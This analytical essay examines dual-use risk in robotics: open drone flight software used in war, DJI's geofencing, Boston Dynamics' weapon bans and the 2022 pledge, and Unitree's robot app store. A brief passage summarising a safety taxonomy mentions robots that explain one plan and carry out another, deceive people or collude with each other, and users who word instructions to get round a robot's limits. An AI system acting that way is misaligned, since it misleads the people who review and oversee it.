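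Betaflight is a useful test of Righetti and Boulanin's scoring method, which they do not apply to a real project. In 2015 a careful developer might have rated the likelihood of misuse as low, because no armed group was publicly known to have killed anyone with a converted hobby drone, and the severity as medium, because one small drone can hurt only a few people. That gives a score of 2, and the developer would have published. In 2026 both ratings would be high, for a score of 9, even counting only attacks on civilians, although the software's basic job has not changed. The 2015 developer would have underrated the likelihood and based the severity rating on one drone instead of millions.

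The advice for a score of 9 is to reduce the risk drastically or avoid it, but Betaflight's developers can no longer do either because the code is public. The matrix is most useful before release, when developers know least about the risk's likelihood.

The matrix also handles tail risk poorly. A rare catastrophe (1 × 3) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (3 × 1), and "low" likelihood covers both one chance in 20 and one in a million. The published example is also inconsistent, since its grid labels a score of 3 "medium" but its key counts 3 as low and lists 6 as both medium and high. Developers could fix these problems by writing down rough probabilities and numbers of victims instead of ratings. The shared application that disabled 10,000 robots at once would then stand out. Under the matrix, it might score 3 and need no action.

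### Four proposals

Righetti and Boulanin do not want robotics to close up, and they think indiscriminate secrecy would be very damaging. They make four proposals.

Universities would teach dual-use risk and cybersecurity in ordinary robotics courses, where students design actual systems, as well as in separate ethics classes. This is the easiest of the four to begin because it needs no international agreement.

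Funders, journals and professional societies would reward risk assessment. A funder could require an assessment as a condition of a grant, a conference could review it as part of a paper, and a society could publish checklists or give awards.

The field would also limit the spread of high-risk material. Preprint servers could screen robotics papers, as biology and medicine servers already do. Code repositories could require people to identify themselves and state their purpose before downloading certain files. A professional body could sort projects into risk levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and record actual cases of misuse. Developers could also release their work in stages, as OpenAI did with its language models.

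Finally, roboticists would agree on which uses they consider unacceptable and prohibit them in licences or terms of use. A developer could then refuse updates to an offender, revoke access or sue. Boston Dynamics already forbids customers to arm its walking robots.

The first two proposals change what well-meaning developers do. They might have led ArduPilot's team to discuss weapons before 2018, but they would not have affected the Islamic State. Identity checks would have hindered it somewhat, but it was already good at buying through front companies, and ArduPilot's licence allows anyone who passes the check to give the code to someone who would fail it. For the fourth proposal, Righetti and Boulanin suggest putting terms of use into "specific open-source licenses", but a licence that prohibits weapons does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Such a ban would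 probably deter established companies, which have something to lose in court, much more than armies or militias.

The record of misuse cases may be the most valuable item on the list. UN monitors count casualties by type of weapon, and Haugstvedt had to assemble his list of attacks from open sources. If someone also recorded the software and hardware found in each drone, the debate about openness would depend less on guesswork.

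### Geofencing

Geofencing is software that keeps a drone out of certain areas. The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced it around airports in 2013 and later added other sites. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its GPS position with a map of restricted areas and by default would not take off in or fly into them. A user with a verified account could unlock some areas for a legitimate job.

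The coalition applied the same idea during the battle for Mosul by trying to cover the whole city with a no-fly zone for commercial drones. The Islamic State reportedly got around it, in some cases by adjusting the drones' software, though Rassler was unsure how well the group's methods worked.

DJI has since replaced most of its hard limits with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reports that the change began in several European countries in January 2024. DJI made the same change in the United States on 13 January 2025, and its apps there now display the aviation authority's map (DJI, 2025). That November it extended the policy to all its remaining markets. In an article defending the decision, DJI calls geofencing an educational tool rather than a means of enforcement, and notes that it introduced the system voluntarily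 when there were few rules for drones. AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports that some observers suspected DJI of retaliating for American threats to ban its products, and that DJI denied this.

A small DJI drone damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting wildfires over Los Angeles on 9 January, four days before the American change, according to the dates in Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. Critics of the change pointed to the accident, but it is evidence that the old system could fail. The authorities had closed the airspace only temporarily, and geofencing for temporary closures depends heavily on a live data connection. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) raises a better objection. Drones under 250 grams lost their geofencing too, and their pilots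 can switch off Remote ID, the signal authorities use to identify a drone in flight.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of unauthorised flights before and after DJI replaced hard limits with warnings. DJI made the change at different times in different countries, so aviation authorities could attempt one. A warning probably works about as well as a hard limit for pilots who didn't know the rules. Any increase in unauthorised flights should come from pilots who knowingly break the rules but lack the skill or patience to defeat a lock.

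Skilled and determined people could already avoid DJI's limit. They could alter the software on a DJI drone, buy from a manufacturer that doesn't use geofencing, or build a drone that runs Betaflight or ArduPilot. ArduPilot's developers could add a map of restricted areas like DJI's, but anyone could delete it and share the altered version. A limit would hold for everyone only if all manufacturers sold flight controllers that reject unapproved software. ArduPilot's licence exists partly to prevent this, because such controllers would also leave owners without software updates if the manufacturer went out of business.

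### The case for open robotics

*Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (Palma, 2026) argues that this openness is good for safety. Palma has a stake in the question because he works at Hugging Face, which publishes the open-source robotics software LeRobot, but his arguments deserve to be tested on their merits.

Palma argues that outsiders can inspect open systems, find faults and check what companies claim about them. Cryptographers learned to distrust secret ciphers and to rely on published ones that many people had tried to break. The comparison works for bugs and security holes but not for misuse, because a drone that attacks a cyclist may be running code with no bugs. XZ Utils, which Palma does not discuss, supports both sides, since open development let strangers submit the malicious code and let other people find it.

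Palma also argues that the real obstacle is hardware and manufacturing, not software. People can download code but not motors, batteries, factories or industrial skill, so he thinks governments should put controls on the physical step. He cites biosecurity researchers who favour screening orders for synthetic genes over restricting publications. Righetti and Boulanin also cite the gene-synthesis industry, but in support of identity checks for downloading code. The analogy better supports Palma, because gene-synthesis companies screen orders for a physical product.

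His conclusion fits small drones poorly, however. Ukraine can now make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, according to its security council, and even the Islamic State, with most of the world against it, obtained enough drones for a bombing campaign. Some parts manufacturers impose controls. Holybro, which makes flight controllers, rules out sales for weapons and sales to Russia, Iran and several other countries in its *Code of Conduct*. But such a company mostly has to rely on what its customers tell it, and the same parts go into racing drones. Physical obstacles should matter more for humanoid robots, which are much harder to build, at least until they too become cheap.

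His argument about defenders is stronger here. Ukraine was invaded, and its manufacturers could build on free flight software that they did not have to write or license. OSW names several important drone producers that emerged only after the invasion. According to ArduPilot's licence page, a company can take the basic flight code for free and spend its money on higher-level features. Russian manufacturers could use the same code on the same terms. Openness seems to have helped small producers against large ones more reliably than it helped defenders against attackers.

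Palma worries most about a few companies controlling robots through central services that can fail or change without notice. The flaw in DJI's robot vacuums is a good example. DJI's removal of geofencing shows how far one company's choice can reach, since it ended the safeguard in country after country on its own authority. Open-source projects can also create correlated failures. A flaw in Betaflight, for example, could affect drones from dozens of manufacturers, but owners would be free to inspect the fix, write their own or stay on an older version.

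The Islamic State's heavy reliance on drones from commercial manufacturers is perhaps the most awkward fact for both sides. Righetti and Boulanin themselves call falling prices the main reason soldiers in Ukraine could convert commercial drones, with open software and 3D printing as further causes. Without open-source flight software, the Islamic State could probably still have run much of its campaign, and Ukraine would have had a harder time building its drone industry.

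### Did anyone see this coming?

People foresaw the general danger well before the events. In a 2016 report, Rassler listed 15 ways in which violent groups might misuse drones. But the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague observes that until recently much of the literature consisted of speculative scenarios, with less attention to how a drone threat develops and which threats can be reduced. An army can't tell from a list of 15 possibilities which ones to prepare for, and General Thomas's troops still had only small arms when the drones arrived.

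Forecasts improved once there was a real case to study. In 2018 Rassler predicted that similar drones would spread to other regions and other kinds of groups, that attackers would use several at once, and that land and sea drones would follow. Most of this has happened. For example, Ukraine's forces received more than 15,000 ground robots in 2025. But Rassler wrote mainly about terrorists and hybrid warfare, and he did not predict that a country would build millions of FPV drones a year.

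Manufacturers and regulators learned mostly about civilian use from early civilian sales. Pilots strayed near airports, and in January 2015 a DJI drone came down near the White House. These incidents led to better geofencing and to rules for pilots. Someone who looked at the accident record in 2015 would have worried about airliners. The record showed little about how drones would be used in war, because hobbyists were not trying to kill anyone and had no enemy trying to shoot their drones down. ArduPilot's code had been public for almost seven years when the Islamic State first killed someone with a drone, and for more than twelve when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

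Those years of civilian sales also changed the risk by making drones cheaper, improving the software and training many pilots, so a supply was ready when armies and armed groups wanted small drones. If governments had restricted sales, they would have learned less about ordinary accidents and might have delayed the military uses, though probably not for long, since states could have developed small drones themselves. ArduPilot's developers pledged not to support weapons only after the Islamic State's drone campaign had peaked, and they could not recall the code.

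## Boston Dynamics' Spot and the pledge not to arm general-purpose robots

Unlike ArduPilot's developers, the American robot manufacturer Boston Dynamics can forbid customers to weaponize its products, because it signs a contract with each of them. Its best-known product is Spot, a four-legged robot that can climb stairs and open doors. Spot went on open sale in June 2020 for just under $75,000, and online buyers had to agree not to arm it, according to CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale For $75,000*.

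Boston Dynamics offers a software development kit that lets outsiders write applications for Spot and build payloads, the equipment it carries. The same robot can look for gas leaks, inspect unexploded ordnance or examine a building after a fire. Researchers can also buy a licence to program Spot's individual joints, although the company warns that the robot may then behave unexpectedly. Spot's own software remains proprietary, and customers may not reverse-engineer it.

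### What a buyer agrees to

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (December 2025) restrict how customers may use the robot but do not require them to submit their applications for approval. The terms prohibit intentionally using Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable any weapon. They also prohibit illegal uses and unstructured use in the home. American police forces must publish a policy covering surveillance, civil rights and weaponization before their first robot arrives.

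A customer who arms a Spot faces several consequences:

- The warranty is void.
- The software licence ends automatically, and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions.
- The customer must cover claims by people the robot injures, except where Boston Dynamics is itself at fault.
- A clause that normally protects both sides from claims for indirect losses no longer applies, so the company could try to recover lost sales, for example.

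Boston Dynamics has interpreted the ban broadly. Seth Davis, an employee, told Gizmodo Australia that it also covered "simulating harming people". In the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*, the company's vice president for business development mentioned turning away someone who wanted a Spot for a haunted house.

Boston Dynamics has much more control over a robot it leases than over one it sells. Under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease*, the company still owns the robot and may inspect it on ten days' notice. If the company receives credible information that a customer intends to break an important term, it may cancel the lease and repossess the robot. The customer may not pass the robot to anyone else without permission. A buyer owns the hardware from delivery, and the terms of sale include no right to inspect it. Leasing is probably the better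 safeguard against misuse, but it also gives the manufacturer more of the kind of power that Sony used against AiboPet.

### The paintball gun

In 2021 MSCHF, a New York art collective known for publicity stunts, put a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought and placed the robot in an empty gallery in Brooklyn. Visitors to the project's website took turns steering it from their phones and firing at the walls and the artworks. A Digital Trends reporter drove it from thousands of miles away (*They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*). MSCHF wanted to draw attention to the robot's military potential, according to The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog to warn public*.

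Boston Dynamics knew about the plan in advance. According to The Daily Dot, it suggested alternatives, such as having the robot's arm hold a paintbrush. When MSCHF went ahead, the company publicly condemned any portrayal of its technology that "promotes violence, harm, or intimidation", The Daily Dot reported. MSCHF claimed that the company had offered it two free robots if it removed the gun, according to Defector's *Boston Dynamics: Robot Cop Dog Should Not Be Used To Intimidate*. Boston Dynamics called MSCHF's account of their dealings inaccurate, according to All Global News' *MSCHF Remote Control Paintball Gun*, which appears to be a repost of another outlet's story.

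Under the 2025 terms, Boston Dynamics could have ended MSCHF's licence and disabled the robot. The 2021 wording may have been different, but the ban on arming Spot already existed. Matthew Rayfield's *Spot's Rampage*, a short page about the event, says that the robot "didn't make it very long" but gives no cause, so it is not evidence that the company switched it off. A lawsuit would have taken much longer than the event and given MSCHF more publicity.

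The project did little harm, but it exposed two weaknesses in relying on a contract. Penalties work poorly against a buyer who profits from breaking the rules, as MSCHF did from the attention. A contract also binds only the customer, and MSCHF connected the robot to a website that let strangers, whom Boston Dynamics had never checked, fire the gun.

### The 2022 letter

In October 2022 six robotics companies published an open letter titled "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized". The signatories were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. According to Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities*, they promised not to weaponize their robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so. Boston Dynamics says it acted because a few people had made "makeshift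 efforts" to arm robots on general sale.

Boston Dynamics conceded that its own commitment was not enough and called on other robotics companies to make similar pledges. It said it would discuss intended uses with prospective customers and work with lawmakers to prohibit misuse. In Robohub's *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022), Open Robotics, which then maintained ROS, encouraged ROS users to press their local lawmakers to act. But it admitted that the permissive licences on its software made it "difficult, if not impossible" to stop people building weapons with it, so, like ArduPilot's team, it could only refuse to help them.

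The pledge covered general-purpose robots, not machines designed as weapons for an army. Boston Dynamics said it would still supply police and military agencies for tasks that keep people out of danger. Ghost Robotics did not sign. According to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, it had built a rifle-carrying robot dog and marketed it to the military. The pledge required little change from Boston Dynamics, which already forbade its customers to arm Spot, and it bound none of the companies that sold armed robots.

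Armed robot dogs have continued to appear. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reported that American lawmakers wanted military officials to examine the threat from these robots. The law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) mentions people in the United States who sell robots with flamethrowers and put machine guns on robot dogs. Mintz does not name the manufacturers, so its examples don't show whether a signatory broke the pledge.

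A photograph of an armed Unitree robot would not be enough to show that Unitree had broken the pledge. Unitree would clearly break it by arming the robot itself, but not merely because a customer or second-hand buyer did so without its knowledge. The hardest case is when a manufacturer learns that a customer is arming its robots and keeps selling to that customer. This seems incompatible with the promise not to support others in arming robots, although the manufacturer might argue that an ordinary sale is not support. To judge compliance, an outsider would need to know who sold the robot, what the manufacturer knew, and whether it then withheld parts and updates. The manufacturer holds most of that information, and a voluntary pledge gives nobody else a right to see it.

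Companies can also change their minds about voluntary limits. Skydio, an American drone manufacturer that did not sign the letter, had a reputation for restricting the military from arming its drones. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said in June 2026 that he had "gotten some things wrong" on the subject. EFF understood him to be more open to arming drones in some contexts than many people had expected.

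### Licences that restrict use

A licence can turn a promise like this into an obligation for users. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) summarises a draft Ethical Robot License that Diana Cooper, then a law student at the University of Ottawa, proposed at the conference that year. Under the draft, users could not turn a robot into a weapon, give it the ability to defend itself, or build it for certain police functions, including surveillance, interrogation and executions. The draft also restricted some military uses. Designers would have to ensure that robots collected personal data only if people opted in. Users would enter their projects in a central database and keep the record of modifications up to date.

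The software's copyright owner would normally be the one to enforce such a licence. Someone who copies or changes a program in breach of its conditions may lose permission to use it, and the owner can then sue. A person injured by the robot generally could not enforce the licence because they are not a party to it. If dozens of volunteers wrote the software, it may be unclear which of them would pay for a lawsuit, and an anonymous user in another country would be hard to sue. Cooper agreed that the licence would not physically prevent anyone from doing what it forbade.

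Another difficulty, raised by the conference panellist Brad Templeton, is that open-source developers value the freedom to share, change and use technology. A project that adopted the licence would no longer count as open source, and some contributors would probably leave for a project without such restrictions.

Cooper also intended the licence to divide liability between manufacturers and users. A user who armed a robot would break a written condition, making it easier to hold that user responsible. The database would also show a court who had changed the robot and when. This addresses Calo's worry that nobody will be able to tell which of several contributors caused an accident, provided that people register their changes honestly, which those planning to hurt someone presumably would not do.

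But a contract can only divide costs between the people who agreed to it. Suppose a customer arms a robot, the robot injures a neighbour, and a court orders the manufacturer to pay the neighbour $500,000. The contract may entitle the manufacturer to recover that sum from the customer, but if the customer has only $50,000, the manufacturer must pay the other $450,000 itself. Calo's proposed immunity would have stopped the neighbour from suing the manufacturer.

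Under Spot's terms, Boston Dynamics covers claims against the buyer only for injuries "caused exclusively by Defects" in the robot. The buyer covers most other claims, unless Boston Dynamics was negligent. If a defect and the buyer's own application both contributed to an accident, the buyer would seem to bear most of the cost, even with no way of finding the defect.

### What contract terms can and cannot do

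Contract terms can make misuse expensive. If a buyer expects Boston Dynamics to discover one breach in ten and disable the robots involved, arming a new $75,000 Spot has an expected cost of $7,500, not counting any lawsuit. That might deter a security company that wants to frighten trespassers, but it would not deter someone planning a murder.

They also give the manufacturer clear grounds for refusing a sale, a repair or an update. Refusal works best when customers depend on the manufacturer for service and software, as Spot's owners do, and much less well for a cheap robot that an owner can repair or replace, or for one that runs open-source software.

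A written ban can also help a court establish fault. Because of the ban, the buyer has a harder time claiming ignorance, and the manufacturer can more easily argue that the buyer alone was to blame. But an injured person could also cite the ban as proof that the manufacturer foresaw the misuse and should have designed the robot to prevent it.

The main practical problem is discovering a breach. Spot's terms let Boston Dynamics use data from its robots to provide support and improve its products, but don't mention checking for misuse. MSCHF announced its plans, but someone using a Spot to intimidate a former partner would keep quiet. Resale adds to the problem, because the terms don't require a buyer to make the next owner accept the same restrictions. They do forbid the buyer to transfer the software, so a second-hand owner may have no legal right to run it, but Boston Dynamics can act on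 this only if it learns that the robot has a new owner.

A contract does very little against tail risk, because an attacker who took control of many robots at once through a software flaw would not be a customer bound by its terms. Boston Dynamics' power to disable robots might help stop such an attack, if the company can use it remotely. But every Spot would share that remote switch, so whoever gained control of it could disable them all, much as one flaw in DJI's servers exposed thousands of vacuums.

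### Bills on armed robots

Boston Dynamics supports legislation, perhaps because a law can apply to people who have not signed the pledge. In July 2025, the company testified for a Massachusetts bill together with the industry groups MassRobotics and AUVSI, according to The Robot Report. The ACLU of Massachusetts also backs the bill.

The House version of the Massachusetts bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot or drone equipped with a weapon. A first offender would serve at least 18 months in prison, and a fourth offence would carry 10 to 15 years. Using even an unarmed robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone would be a separate crime. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages and recover legal fees, a right that Spot's terms of sale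 do not give to bystanders.

The bill exempts the US Department of Defense, the Massachusetts National Guard and military contractors working within their contracts. The state attorney general could grant waivers for education, entertainment and research into preventing weaponization, so an event like MSCHF's might be legal with a waiver. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives or, when someone's life is in imminent danger, to destroy property. These exceptions do not appear to cover a case like the one in Dallas in 2016, when police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot.

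An earlier Massachusetts bill lapsed at the end of 2024 (BillTrack50, 2024). The House passed the new one 155 to 1. When Mintz published its article on 20 July 2026, the bill was before the Senate Committee on Ways and Means, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July. In November, Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that Americans had no laws protecting them from armed police robots. This suggests the bill had not become law, since it would have restricted the police.

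California's legislature passed a milder bill in 2024, with fines of $100 to $2,000, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024). The highest fine is less than 3% of Spot's launch price, so a buyer would lose far more if Boston Dynamics disabled the robot. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *AB 2681 Veto Message* (2024) that he supported its aim, but that it would stop police from using robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed, barricaded suspects. The Massachusetts bill seems open to the same objection.

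Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a New York proposal and a stricter one in Montana that would also cover local police. In July 2026, Mintz still considered Massachusetts the state furthest along.

The Massachusetts bill applies to armed robots and does not mention software. Under the wording of the main ban, a developer who published an application that helped a robot aim a gun would commit an offence only if they also made, altered, supplied, possessed or operated an armed robot. The ban also would not apply to a manufacturer that sold an unarmed robot to a customer who later armed it.

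## Unitree's app store for humanoid robots

Unitree, the Chinese manufacturer that joined Boston Dynamics in the 2022 pledge, runs an app store for its G1 humanoid robot. Owners can download movements made by strangers and run them without writing code. According to TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store*, the G1 cost about $13,500 when the store appeared. That is less than a fifth of Spot's launch price. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* reports that Unitree shipped more humanoids than any other company in 2025. In August 2026, Unitree became the first humanoid manufacturer to list on mainland China's stock market, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026).

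### What an action is and how it reaches a robot

Unitree opened the store as a public beta in December 2025. *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing* (Liao, 2025) lists three initial downloads: Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee. The store opened fully on 7 May 2026 under the name UniStore, with actions including dancing, boxing and striding.

An action is a packaged program containing a predefined sequence of motion and logic, according to *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*, an article by RoboStore, which resells the robots. The action called Bruce Lee, for example, uses motion-capture data (a recording of how a body moves) and algorithms to transfer the martial artist's moves to the robot.

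To install an action, an owner connects the robot to a phone app, picks the action and presses a button. The robot downloads the software from Unitree's cloud servers, and the owner then starts the action from the phone. The store shows who developed each action, but Unitree wants running a downloaded action to feel the same as running a built-in one. This is convenient, but it makes it easy for owners to forget that a stranger wrote the software.

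Users can upload movements they have trained themselves. They can also share datasets recorded on real robots, which other people use to train or improve new movements. A flawed or malicious dataset could therefore affect many movements made by developers who did nothing wrong, and a reviewer who looked only at the finished movements might not notice that they relied on the same dataset.

It is unclear whether anyone at Unitree reviews what users upload. When the beta began, TechRadar could not tell whether Unitree would vet software as Apple does. RoboStore says the developer manual covers how to build, upload and update an action, but RoboStore doesn't mention any safety tests or grounds for rejection. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills*, which summarises a May 2026 report by the trade publication DIGITIMES, notes that the DIGITIMES report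 doesn't describe review procedures, simulation requirements or update policies. Unitree may check submissions without publishing how, but owners then can't judge whether the checks are adequate.

### How many applications are there?

eWeek's *Unitree Launches the World's First Robot App Store* (2025) reported on 19 December 2025 that the store already had 237 applications and more than 1,200 developers. It gives no source for these numbers, although in the next paragraph it cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr for Unitree's business targets. Other reports counted 24 actions when the store opened fully, almost five months later.

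The larger figure, 237, is hard to believe as a count of applications an owner could download. eWeek puts 38% of them in logistics and warehousing, 29% in industrial manufacturing and 17% in service robots. That leaves at most 16%, or about 38 applications, for entertainment, yet the same article describes most of the store's apps as entertainment. Liao and RoboStore, writing about the same beta, name three actions, all for show. The 237 may include projects that developers had registered or planned, but that is a guess. A few dozen actions seems the better figure for estimating risk, though the number of robots running each action would be more useful.

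### Other robot stores

Unitree's competitor AgiBot introduced Link Craft in October 2025. The Hangzhou government's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* describes it as a free platform on which people can create robot movements without coding. Link Craft makes developing easier (Zittrain's "ease of mastery"), while Unitree's UniStore mainly makes sharing easier (his "transferability"). A tool like Link Craft will probably bring in more careless developers than malicious ones, since most people who choreograph a robot without knowing robotics will mean no harm.

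OpenMind, a robotics software company, has a store that spans several manufacturers' robots. This could make owners less dependent on one company, but it complicates testing. Humanoid.guide points out that a skill built around one robot's hardware, sensors and control software may have limited use on another. If a store offers 50 applications for each of eight robots, a reviewer has to test 400 combinations and repeat some of the tests whenever a manufacturer updates its software. The companies involved also have to settle which of them will investigate an accident and which can stop the application.

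Hugging Face's store for Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot, offers a different kind of app. Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026) reported around 200 apps in May 2026, including cooking assistants, apps resembling baby monitors and one that watches whether its user is distracted from work. The company's chief executive said he had built an office receptionist in less than two hours. Reachy Mini can't knock anyone over, but its apps watch people and respond to what they do. A child may be hurt if parents rely on a baby monitor app that fails.

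### The same movement in a different room

A robot action that works safely in one place can cause harm in another, even if it contains no error and runs exactly the same way. Suppose a developer perfects a spinning kick in a gym with a rubber floor and three metres of clear space on every side. If another owner downloads it and runs it in a living room, the robot's foot could hit a table or a child. On a polished floor, the robot's standing foot may slip, causing it to fall over.

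Humanoid.guide notes that a downloaded movement may have to allow for joint limits, different terrain, recovery from a stumble and conditions that vary between sites. TechRadar judged that Unitree's robots mostly run fixed routines and can do little about unexpected events. A robot with these limits depends on a person to notice problems, such as a room that is too small for the movement.

Unitree's warranty, as set out in its *Terms & Policies*, does not cover damage from walking on ice or glass, from falls on level ground, or from collisions with people or objects in a "complex environment". It also excludes damage from programs that users run in developer mode, such as when a robot hits a sharp object or drives a joint past its limit. The terms don't mention actions from the store. An owner who presses a button in Unitree's own app would probably not think of that as developer mode, but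 Unitree might still refuse a free repair under the exclusion for falls. These clauses concern repairs to the robot and don't settle who compensates an injured person.

The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH requires anyone who deploys its humanoid to first assess the site comprehensively and confirm that it is safe, stable and suitable. This requirement is sensible for a factory with a safety engineer, but a family that downloads a dance for a birthday party is unlikely to make such an assessment.

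Reliability figures have the same limitation, because a robot that rarely fails in one building may fail often in another. Reliability also has to be very high. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which means 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a month, it could fail no more than once in about 300,000 movements.

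A store could reduce the problem with fairly little effort. Each action could come with a statement of the floor and clear space it needs, and the robot could check its surroundings and not start if they didn't match. The G1 already has a depth camera and a 3D laser scanner, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from CIIRC, an institute at the Czech Technical University. A check at the start would detect the table, but not a child who ran in halfway through the kick. To avoid hitting the child, the robot would need to keep monitoring its surroundings and be able to stop without falling over, which is difficult with one foot in the air.

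### Dances and chores

An application that makes a robot tidy a kitchen has all the physical risks of one that makes it dance, and several others. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of robots that follow open-ended instructions into contextual hazards, misalignment and adversarial actors.

Contextual hazards depend on the situation as well as on the robot. Some are physical, and engineers can describe these as a set of unsafe states, such as "hand inside a wall" or "leaning too far to recover", and design the controller to avoid them. Engineers have developed methods for this over decades, some with strong guarantees. Other hazards are semantic, meaning that the robot has to understand what things are for. A robot should not serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, give a one-year-old an uncut blueberry or leave a blanket on a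 space heater. Nobody can write out all such rules in advance. The harm may also come much later than the mistake, as with the blanket, and by then it may be hard to tell which application was responsible.

Misalignment is behaviour that goes against people's values even though the user meant well. A robot may make a wrong plan, or it may carry out a right plan badly, for example by crushing a bag of crisps while fetching it. It may also give a sensible explanation and then do something else, so its explanations are a poor guide for reviewers. Sinha and colleagues also count offensive gestures as misalignment, along with more speculative dangers such as robots deceiving people or colluding with one another.

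Adversarial actors are people who misuse the robot's abilities or attack its software. They range from a user testing whether the robot will obey a slightly unsafe request to an attacker who wants to injure someone.

The categories overlap. Sinha and colleagues use the example of a robot that cuts a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance both to show why context matters and to illustrate misaligned reasoning. Their taxonomy also has no separate category for conflicts between two developers' applications, one of the four routes to harm described earlier. The taxonomy is still useful for comparing the two kinds of application.

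| Risk | Packaged dance | Application that interprets instructions and handles objects |
|---|---|---|
| Physical hazard | Kicks a table or slips on a smooth floor | The same, plus spills and dropped objects |
| Semantic hazard | Few, since the robot handles nothing | Mixes bleach with ammonia while cleaning |
| Misalignment | Makes an insulting gesture | Crushes what it fetches, or sweeps rubbish under the rug |
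| Adversarial actor | Tampered package, or an owner who aims a kick at someone | The same, plus instructions worded to get round its limits |

A dance is nearly the same every time, so a reviewer can run it a hundred times on several floors and see almost everything it will do, except how the robot behaves around furniture. An application that takes instructions can behave in many more ways. Ten tasks, 20 objects and five kinds of people in the room already make 1,000 combinations, without counting changes to the wording of the instruction or the order of the tasks.

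Unitree plans to move towards robots that do chores. In December 2025, eWeek reported that its founder, Wang Xingxing, hoped for robots that would tidy a table or fetch water on a spoken command, perhaps as early as 2026. If such applications reach the store, Unitree will need to review them differently from dances. A store that offered open-ended software for a strong, mobile robot would be considerably riskier than either Reachy Mini's open-ended applications on a small robot or the G1 store's mostly fixed routines on a large one.

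Someone could use even a dance routine to hurt people intentionally. Boston Dynamics interpreted its ban on armed robots as covering even simulated harm to people, whereas Unitree opened its store with a martial arts routine. The routine doesn't break Unitree's pledge, which concerns weapons, and using a humanoid to kick someone would be expensive and awkward. But the difference suggests that two companies that signed the same letter can have very different ideas of acceptable use.

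### How the parts of a robot application interact

A robot application usually consists of several programs, often written by different people. In a study of ROS, Xu and colleagues map how these programs, called nodes, affect one another. In a navigation application, one node estimates the robot's position, a second builds a map of obstacles, a third plans a route, a fourth turns the route into speeds, and a fifth turns the speeds into motor commands.

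A single bad node can corrupt the output of many good ones because the nodes interact. They interact directly when they share information. If the first node reports a position two metres to the left of the true one, a route planner that is working correctly may send the robot down the stairs. They also interact indirectly through the robot's surroundings. When the motor commands move the robot, the cameras record a different scene and the map changes.

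Xu and colleagues assumed that some nodes in any application are untrusted, because nobody checked the code that outsiders submitted to ROS. The bugs and vulnerabilities they counted affected 51 components, 37 robots and 34 vendors, so avoiding one supplier would not have solved the problem. Of the 941 code repositories they examined, 340 had no description of what their code was for, which makes it hard for a developer to notice that a component is doing something it shouldn't.

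They distinguish three types of dangerous interaction:

- In a general risk, several nodes can change the same information, and one of them sends false values.
- A robot-specific risk arises when the robot moves too fast for its image recognition. At one metre per second and ten images per second, it travels 10 centimetres between images. If one node raises the speed to three metres per second while another cuts the rate to two images per second, it travels 1.5 metres without looking.
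- A mission-specific risk is a violation of what the user expects the robot to do, such as staying out of a certain room.

Their system, RTron, reads the application's source code and finds the nodes that could cause such interactions. It then adds programs called coordination nodes alongside them, without changing the original nodes. The user chooses rules when launching the application, and the coordination nodes enforce them while the robot runs. In the example above, a rule could slow the robot whenever image recognition fell behind. RTron also identified 198 high-risk interactions in four larger applications, including Autoware and Apollo, which are used in self-driving cars.

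Xu and colleagues describe RTron's performance overhead as negligible, both in preparing an application and in running it. That would make RTron an attractive safeguard, but it should be tested separately on humanoids, because a robot on two legs has to keep correcting its balance while a check runs, whereas a wheeled robot can wait for the check to finish. RTron also needs the application's source code, which a developer may not want to hand over, and it depends on the operating system and the core ROS libraries being sound.

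Support for ROS 1, the version that Xu and colleagues catalogued, ended in 2025. Its successor, ROS 2, can authenticate and encrypt messages between nodes if developers turn this on. This keeps outsiders from forging messages, but it does not stop a node that belongs to the application from sending false ones. The ROS 2 design documents warn that an attacker may compromise third-party components during distribution.

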